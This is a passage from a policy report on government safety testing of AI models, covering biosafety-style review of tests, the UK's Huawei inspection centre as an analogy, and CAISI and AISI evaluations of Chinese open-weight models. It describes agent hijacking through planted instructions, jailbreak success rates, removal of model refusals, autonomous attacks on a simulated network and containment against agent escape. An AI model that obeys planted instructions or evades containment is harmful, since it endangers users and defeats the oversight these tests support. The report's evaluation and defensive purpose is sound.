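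The 2024 approach fits this case better than the 2026 one. A ban on creating dangerous things makes some sense for a virus, which may never exist if nobody makes it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards, so a ban on government tests would mostly keep the government from learning what attackers can already find out. This is a good reason to allow the test, though it doesn't justify every version of it.

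Before making an altered copy of the model, the team should write down which decision the test result could change. A high biology score might lead officials to warn companies that make DNA to order, and a high hacking score might lead them to press power companies to fix known weaknesses sooner. If the government would give the same advice whatever the score, the copy isn't worth making.

Reviewers next consider safer alternatives. The testers can leave the weights unchanged and put their questions to the model as it is, use harmless tasks that need similar skills, or word their questions to get past the refusals. They may also find that a stranger has already published a copy without safeguards, but using it would give them a second set of files they can't vouch for. An alternative can replace the riskier test only if it is "equally efficacious". A low score from a model that still refuses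 some questions is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from it, so a weaker test doesn't rule out the stronger one just because it is safer. The safer test should usually come first, though, because if the unaltered model already gives an attacker serious help, the government has enough to act on.

Reviewers should treat removing a model's refusals and adding skills as separate requests. Removing refusals mostly exposes capabilities the model already gained from the developer's training. Training it further on hacking or virology could create capabilities that don't exist outside the laboratory, especially if the training material is secret. This comes closer to what worried people about the H5N1 experiments, and it needs a much stronger justification.

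The altered weights need the treatment that the 2024 policy gave to enhanced pathogens. A named person should be responsible for them, and the laboratory should know how many copies exist, including backups, and when it will delete them. Researchers will want to keep the weights to compare with next year's model, but they can usually keep the scores and test questions instead and remake the weights if needed. The record of how they made the weights belongs in the same restricted storage as the weights.

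The team should agree on stopping conditions before anyone sees a result, because excitement about a result can cloud judgment about how much further to go. Work should stop if a copy of the model is unaccounted for or if there is any sign that the model has reached a system outside the test. The testers should also stop once they have their answer. If the agreed threshold for a warning is reliable help with one stage of an attack, showing that the model can manage the remaining stages adds danger without changing the advice. The 2026 policy's rule to halt at once and report within 24 hours would be easy to apply here if the report went to someone outside the testing team.

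### Deciding what to publish

The H5N1 board had to decide what to publish after the work was finished. An AI laboratory can make most of these decisions in its plan by stating what it will release if the result is low, medium or high.

Full publication is reasonable if the test shows little ability and the questions are harmless. It lets outsiders check the work, which matters when a government is criticising a rival country's product. A summary suits most other cases. It can give the model's name, the type of task, the overall score and its uncertainty, but leave out the hazardous questions and answers and how the testers removed the safeguards. CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek with American models show that a government can publish scores for a named foreign model.

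Deciding what to publish is difficult when a model scores high on a dangerous capability. Publishing even the bare conclusion tells attackers which model to download, but the people who could prepare need to know. A government laboratory has an advantage over the scientists of 2012 because it already has cleared staff and secure channels for passing details to a limited group. Those channels work less well for a hospital or a small DNA company, which may need a plain warning without the evidence behind it. Complete silence is hard to justify unless a warning would help attackers more than defenders, and the plan should set a date to review the decision.

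AI evaluators have published little about how they make these choices. In May 2024, AISI published results for five models, identifying them only by colour names. Withholding the models' identities protects developers and keeps attackers from picking the most useful system, but a warning about a particular foreign model would have to name it. Under the biological policies, the 2026 review body must publish an account of its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. An AI laboratory could do the same for the tests it approved, refused or kept secret.

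### Delay and bad judgement

A new model may be in wide use within days, but the 2024 procedure could have taken six months from classification to approval, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Even the 30-day expedited review of 2026 is slow for a power company that wants to know this week whether it should worry.

Reviewers may also spend the time poorly. The H5N1 board reversed itself within about three months and still split 12 to 6 on one paper. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation worry about the new policy's vague wording. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The same article reports that 40 projects paused in 2025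 will stay paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts warn such limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Reviewers of an untested AI model would have even less evidence to work from.

The best reply is to review classes of experiment in advance. The 2024 policy did some of this by listing work that would not normally need Category 2 review, such as disease surveillance and vaccine testing. NIH is moving the same way in its draft biosafety rules, which would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research", according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). An AI laboratory could sort its tests like this:

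| Proposed test | Approval | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions to the unaltered model | Standing | A machine with no network connection |
| Questions worded to get past the refusals | Standing | Restricted storage for hazardous answers |
| Questions to a copy with its refusals removed | Standing, with notice to reviewers | Counted copies and a deletion date |
| The same copy working as an agent | Individual review | Isolation and stopping conditions agreed for that test |
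| Further training in a dangerous skill | Individual review | Evidence that safer tests can't answer the question |

Most urgent work could then start the same day. Reviewers would spend their time on the last two rows, with an expedited route for real emergencies in those rows. Standing approvals should expire, perhaps after 180 days like the 2024 emergency waiver, because a class of tests that was harmless with this year's models may not be harmless with the next ones. Any test that produces a surprising result should also return to individual review.

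Advance review only partly addresses the worry about judgement. Reviewers can't know how capable an untested model is, and they may misclassify a test. But they can check whether anyone will use the result, whether a safer test would do, and who is holding the altered weights. These checks don't require predicting the model's score, and an outside reviewer is more likely to insist on them than a testing team that is keen to begin.

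## The UK centre that inspected Huawei equipment

Outside reviewers need access to the technology they review, and a foreign company may not want to give it. Britain worked on this problem for more than a decade with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in British phone and broadband networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security flaws in that equipment and report them to the British government. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre.

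Huawei equipment was already carrying British traffic when the government proposed the centre. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply BT's £10 billion network upgrade, and signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). They had legal powers to intervene but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious.

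### Staff, clearance and access

The centre had 22 staff in January 2013 and 39 at the end of 2020, all of them Huawei employees. They needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

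The building met the government's standards for a secure facility, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). When the centre moved in 2018, Huawei's headquarters also had to approve the new site because it would hold all of the company's source code. Staff set up representative versions of the operators' networks in the building and tested products on them. They could do their core work only there, so the pandemic cut their output sharply in 2020.

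Source code is the form of a program that engineers can read and check for mistakes. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the form that a machine runs. The centre needed the source code for each product and for the platform underneath it, but Huawei did not begin to release both until March 2012, sixteen months after the centre opened.

### Could a company-funded centre be independent?

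The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies for Parliament, had assumed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, or to be seen to provide it. It wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff.

GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of defects and had more influence over its engineers than outside contractors would. The centre's director, a former GCHQ deputy director, controlled the centre's budget and hiring. The Intelligence and Security Committee was not persuaded, because GCHQ had compared the centre's staff with contractors rather than with its own employees, and because better engineering would not protect Britain from deliberately planted flaws.

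Huawei presented the centre as proof of good faith. Its managing director, John Frieslaar, said at the opening that it showed a "commitment to building mutual trust", Information Age reported. The company denied direct links to the Chinese government or military and said its employees owned 98.6% of it. It also told the US Congress that engaging in espionage would be "immensely foolish" because it would destroy the business.

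The government kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Kim Darroch, the UK National Security Adviser, accepted that this seemed to create conflicts of interest, but thought it was the best way to keep full access. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for outsiders. Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

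The Oversight Board began work in early 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Officials from several departments and executives from BT and Vodafone also sat on it. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Each year it commissioned a technical review from GCHQ and an independence audit from the accountants Ernst & Young, which the government paid for. It then reported to the national security adviser. It did not run the centre day to day or tell operators what to buy.

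The Board answered the charge of self-policing with the audit, which found no major concerns in any year from 2018 to 2021. The audit was fairly narrow. It covered budgets, hiring, planning and reporting, but not the quality of the testing or access to the building and its computers. It found some lapses. In three cases in 2019, Huawei received reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. In December 2020, the letter that gave the centre's managing director authority over money and staff expired before Huawei issued a new one.

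The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes a more serious problem. A contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, a freedom the Board called "vital". Even an honest tester isn't fully independent if it can't choose what to test.

The best evidence of the centre's independence is that it reported findings very damaging to Huawei. The Board agreed unanimously to publish them, even though Huawei paid for the work and had executives on the Board. This doesn't show whether the centre would have detected a flaw that Huawei had deliberately hidden.

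### Binary equivalence

Inspecting source code is useful only if that code produced the software in the network. Otherwise a company could show inspectors a clean version and ship another, or lose track of which version it had shipped. The Board called the missing proof of this match "binary equivalence". The centre would build a product from the source code it had inspected and compare the result with the binary that Huawei had released. The two did not have to be identical, but the centre would have to explain any differences.

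The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send the full code, and it finished resending the packages during 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones, so the centre had spent years inspecting incomplete material.

Having all the code wasn't enough either, because Huawei could not reliably build the same product twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build machines that still held material from earlier work, and outdated tools that could produce different results from the same input. By mid-2018 one broadband product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with their other systems.

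The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised to extend this to every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted the progress would last, because Huawei was still treating equivalence as a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of its build process.

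Different operators also ran different versions. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei claimed all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so the centre couldn't rely on tests done in other countries.

Even a perfect match proves only that the inspectors read the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

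### What the inspectors found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better testing and some particularly badly written components, and did not think the products had become worse.

The most detailed figures come from a comparison of two versions of a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six, but it still seemed to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

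The inspectors also counted how often the software copied data without checking that it would fit in the space available, a common source of security holes. On one board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions, and 22% of those to another, used the unsafe kind. Some source code gave unsafe functions names that made them look safe. The NCSC thought developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". An inspector who read only the names would have thought these functions were safe, which is another reason to examine the binary.

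Many products also relied on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020. Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, leaving 25% still to deal with.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering, but the flaws could still help any attacker who found them. This judgement covered only the flaws that the centre had found, and there may have been others.

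The centre was much better at finding problems than at getting Huawei to change how it worked. Huawei had rejected a 2016 report from the centre on many of the same problems. It later accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on its engineering, but the NCSC saw no credible plan for spending the money. Huawei fixed individual faults, including all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but the Board found no overall improvement in quality that year.

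### What "limited assurance" meant

The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that any risks from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In 2018 the Board said for the first time that it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

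| Year of testing | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product has a repeatable build | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Work on three more products unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds meet expectations | Specific faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

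The Board used the phrase because it could not be confident of managing the risk over the long term, since nobody could trace most products from source code to binary and Huawei's engineering was poor. It was not criticising the centre, whose staff it called world-class, and it said explicitly that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

The assurance also covered only equipment already in use. The centre knew the faults in those products fairly well, so in an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair them. It had no such knowledge of new products and thought they were highly likely to have new faults.

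The centre was only one part of Britain's defences. Operators also designed their networks to make Huawei equipment hard for attackers to reach, and monitored the equipment's behaviour. The NCSC took the discovery of so many flaws as a sign that the whole approach was working. This is mostly right, since operators can only guard against flaws they know about, although the conclusion also suited the NCSC as an overseer.

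### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks by 2027. The timing suggests that the centre's findings did not cause this decision. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government was still willing to let operators use Huawei under conditions that included the centre's continued work.

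The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. In May 2020, between the two announcements, it tightened its rules on products made abroad with American technology. Huawei was already replacing American components with parts from elsewhere, and the centre had found that the redesigned products would need much more hardware analysis. The NCSC now feared that neither it nor the centre could provide enough assurance for some products, and advised operators to stop buying them.

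So the decision depended on supply and on how far Britain could inspect future products. The centre's record still mattered, because a company with reliable engineering would have been easier to trust during a redesign. But the Board had no input into the 2020 decisions, and its reports did not recommend a ban.

The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so the sanctions blacklist also covered it, and this delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company, still ultimately owned by Huawei.

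### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

The Board's reports are about telecoms equipment, so they apply to AI only by analogy. An AI laboratory can much more easily show that a customer has the same product it tested. If the laboratory downloads an open-weight model, it can calculate a hash, a short string that identifies the file and changes if even one number in the weights changes. A power company can then calculate the hash of its own copy and confirm within minutes that it has the file the government tested. The Huawei centre needed years to make a comparable link for eight builds.

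The centre eventually got source code from Huawei, which its staff could read to learn what the product does. The laboratory has no equivalent for an AI model, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read in that way.

Getting the training data and code from the developer would only partly solve the problem. Repeating the training of a large model could cost millions of dollars and would probably produce slightly different weights. Even an exact match, confirmed by a hash, would not show what the weights do or whether they contain a hidden trigger. The laboratory has to rely mostly on testing the model's behaviour, which may miss such a trigger.

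A hash also covers only the file. A company may compress the weights to run on cheaper machines or train them further, and either would change the hash. It may also give the model new instructions and tools, which can change what the model does without changing the hash. The five base station versions posed a similar problem, but anyone can make another version of an open-weight model. A government report should therefore give the hash along with the software, settings and instructions the testers used, and list the changes that would require a new test.

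Hosted models are harder to identify, because the laboratory has no file to hash. The testers have to trust the developer to give the right name and version, much as the Huawei centre had to accept whatever code headquarters sent. The company may update the model the next day, or run a different version for other customers. Testers can repeat a fixed set of questions to look for changes, but the same model often varies its answers, and similar answers don't prove that the model is the same. The results apply only to the service the laboratory used on the test dates. What CAISI's scores cover therefore depends on whether it downloaded the model or used a hosted copy.

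The Huawei centre's rules for reporting flaws would also need to change. From 2012 the centre reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but it could delay giving Huawei the details of a flaw serious enough to matter nationally, as it did in 2019. Telling Huawei made sense because Huawei could repair its equipment. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next release but not the copies people have already downloaded, so the users of those copies need the warning at least as much as the developer does. A detailed report to the developer might also reveal the government's test questions.

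Britain got Huawei's source code because Huawei wanted to keep selling there and to reassure customers elsewhere. The Intelligence and Security Committee called Britain's use of the company's concern for its reputation "a significant achievement". A government that has already banned a developer's products has less to offer in return for access, so it should plan its tests assuming the developer won't help.

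## Government tests of Chinese AI models, 2025–2026

CAISI has done most of its testing of Chinese models without needing the developers' help, because anyone can download the weights. Between September 2025 and September 2026 it published six evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). In early December 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which CAISI assessed in September, was still the newest Chinese model on the publication list of NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI.

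CAISI wrote these evaluations for people who want to know what the models can do. Most of what it disclosed about containment is in the methods notes, which only make sense alongside the tests they describe.

### DeepSeek in 2025: hijacking and jailbreaking

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It built some of the tests privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's service. DeepSeek therefore had no chance to see the private questions.

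The best-known result concerns agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise their email and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, a hijacked agent forwards them rather than treating the instruction as text to summarise.

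Testers can study hijacking in simulation, without a real victim. CAISI's earlier work used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking. The DeepSeek comparison also used a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

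A buyer can't tell from a ratio alone how often an attack works, since twelve times 1% is 12% and twelve times 8% is 96%. Ticong gives the rates for one kind of attack, in which R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. That is about nine times the American rate, for a different DeepSeek model. The attack still worked on the American agents about once in 25 tries, which is too often for an agent with access to a bank account.

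The simulation also served as containment. If the hijacked agents had used a real mailbox with an open connection, their phishing emails could have reached real people. With simulated tools, testers can record an agent attempting the harmful act without affecting anyone outside the test.

Jailbreaking is a different problem because the attacker is the user, who words a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. When CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong reports that DeepSeek gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar uses in 95 to 100% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models.

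These results matter a great deal to a company that wants to build a public chatbot on DeepSeek. They matter less for judging what a determined attacker could do, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals and won't need a jailbreak. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model.

CAISI also measured political slant. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Since CAISI ran the weights itself, the slant must come from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

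### How far behind? Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. It was the most capable Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and only 7% in English, so testers who had asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures aren't comparable with the DeepSeek ones.)

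The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, is best known for its estimate that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI calculated this with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

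p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task.

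DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different benchmarks. V4 Pro was within four points of GPT-5.5 on competition maths. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a mostly secret set of abstract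 puzzles. Developers can't train a model for questions they have never seen, so CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

The estimate reduces very different skills to one number, and CAISI partly inferred DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The eight months are the age of a comparable American model, not the time DeepSeek would need to catch up. The lag is less reassuring for containment than it sounds, because it implies that a laboratory should treat V4 Pro at least as carefully as it treated GPT-5.

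### GLM-5.2: a Chinese model that resisted hijacking

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July (CAISI 2026, summary). The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI 2026), also describes a more demanding version of the hijacking test.

The test, called HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI collected 31 hijacking attacks from public sources and used each of the three kinds of material to deliver them, pushing the agent towards four malicious tasks. Before the real test, it used a separate set of practice scenarios to choose the best attack for each model and situation, as an attacker might rehearse. In a second round, an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to the model.

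None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In the second round, it seemed to resist attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models. The twelvefold gap of 2025 therefore applied to DeepSeek's models at the time, not to Chinese models in general.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In these tasks, the model must build the most powerful attack it can against a version of V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw. GLM-5.2 seems to have refused requests that sounded criminal but accepted the same kind of work when it looked like a technical exercise.

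CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. This probably made little difference for hacking, since the model didn't refuse the exercises. The gap is more serious for biology, where GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

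CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In its own tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models' lag behind frontier models on these tasks had shrunk from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four or five months. Government precautions based on last year's lag will therefore be too weak.

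### Kimi K3 and the simulated corporate network

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both tests concerned hacking.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models, which the two institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome on this test is an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

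The other test used a cyber range, a practice network that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Each model starts with access to the network and has to work through the steps alone, within a limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

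| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models had completed it in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

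One success in ten matters more to a test laboratory than the average, because the laboratory may run an agent hundreds of times and an escape needs to succeed only once. A forgotten server with old software and no monitoring closely resembles the networks that Kimi K3 can already break into. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, so the laboratory can't rely on the model to refuse.

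### What CAISI disclosed about containment

By the end of July 2026, CAISI had published five evaluations of Chinese models. In the table, "undisclosed" means that CAISI published nothing on that point for that model.

| Model | How CAISI obtained and ran it | What it tested | Main result | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Open weights, run locally | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, political slant | 12 times more likely to be hijacked; answered 94% of jailbreak requests, against 8% | Simulated environment for hijacking |
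| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Undisclosed | Capability, censorship | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Open weights, run on cloud processors | Capability, cost | About eight months behind | Undisclosed |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Weights from Hugging Face, run on CAISI's own cloud-based servers | Capability, hacking, hijacking, safeguards | Hacking ability about four months behind; no public attack hijacked it | Simulated office for hijacking; otherwise undisclosed |
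| Kimi K3, with AISI (July 2026) | Undisclosed | Hacking | Reached step 17 of 32 on average | Simulated network; its isolation undisclosed |

CAISI gave the most detail for GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and did not test models through the hosted services of Z.ai, DeepSeek or any other company. This protects against leaks to the developer. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI cited the methods in its DeepSeek report, which suggests that it ran those weights itself too.

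In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI did not explain what the test machines could connect to, whether anyone checked the model files before loading them, or who watched the agents and could stop them. Its servers were cloud-based, which makes an air gap unlikely, though a cloud customer can block connections to the internet. CAISI may well have had strict measures that it chose not to publish.

It has some reason to keep the details private, since a full account of a laboratory's defences would help anyone planning to attack it. But it could safely say whether an agent had internet access. Readers need to know this to interpret the scores, since an agent with access could have looked up the answers.

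CAISI was more open about which version it tested. It used a compressed form of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that form to customers. It also reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that neither the compression nor its settings had weakened the model. But it did not publish a hash, so a company can only use the name to check that it has the same file.

The missing information matters most for Kimi K3. The two institutes published their results four days before the planned release of the weights, so they must have used a hosted model or received the weights early. They do not say which, and mention only that the "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests. If Moonshot hosted the model, its servers received the test tasks and everything the agent learned about the practice network, which the institutes also use to test American models. If Moonshot supplied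 the weights early, it did not receive this information, but a Chinese developer was cooperating with two foreign governments, which would itself be notable.

### GLM-5.3 and a score that rose fourteenfold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

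The two weeks may have helped defenders, but they don't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and found that the same attacks failed against its own. That commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation, though anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

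Japan's government also tested the model. Its AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, had reported on 2 October that the spread of advanced attack skills to open-weight models was still limited. That conclusion relied on GLM-5.2, so the institute ran the same 41 ExploitBench tasks on GLM-5.3. The new model averaged 0.61 out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

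The staff were suspicious of this result and read the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an attack, so it got no points regardless of what it had written. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges. The institute changed three settings for how the test harness handled the model's reasoning, including whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. It then ran both models again.

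| Model | First run | After the changes | Tasks at the most serious level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, for comparison | – | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |

GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold without any change to the model. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which mattered most. The institute's final figure is close to Z.ai's published 8.70 and a little below CAISI's 9.8, which was based on the best of three attempts at each task. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, so the price won't deter many attackers.

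This is a strong reason not to relax containment after a model's first low score. If the Japanese institute had used graded containment and trusted its first run, it would have put the most capable model in the group at the lowest containment level. The staff caught the mistake partly because outsiders had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at attacks. A laboratory that tests a model before anyone else won't have that warning, so it should at least check the logs for signs that the agent never really attempted the task.

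Smaller differences in method also affect the scores. The American, British and Japanese institutes measured GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench a total of four times in 2026, and the results ranged from 17.5% to 24.4%. A score threshold in a containment rule therefore needs a margin of at least 6.9 percentage points.

The Japanese tests ran each attack in an environment that contained only V8, without the other protections of a real browser. 日本時事新聞 does not report where the model itself ran or what else the test machines could reach.

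### Did the comparisons favour American companies?

Readers have good reason to be suspicious when CAISI, a Commerce Department office, ranks American products above Chinese ones. NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) collected reactions that treated the results as confirmation that Chinese models are "easier to subvert".

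DeepSeek's results look stronger or weaker depending on which American model they are compared with. NIST's summary correctly emphasised that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but the best American models were closed, so they were not an option for people who wanted to download an open-weight model. DeepSeek V3.1 compared much better with gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the same evaluation. It fixed 54.8% of the problems in a standard software test, against 42.6% for gpt-oss, though gpt-oss did better on both hacking tests.

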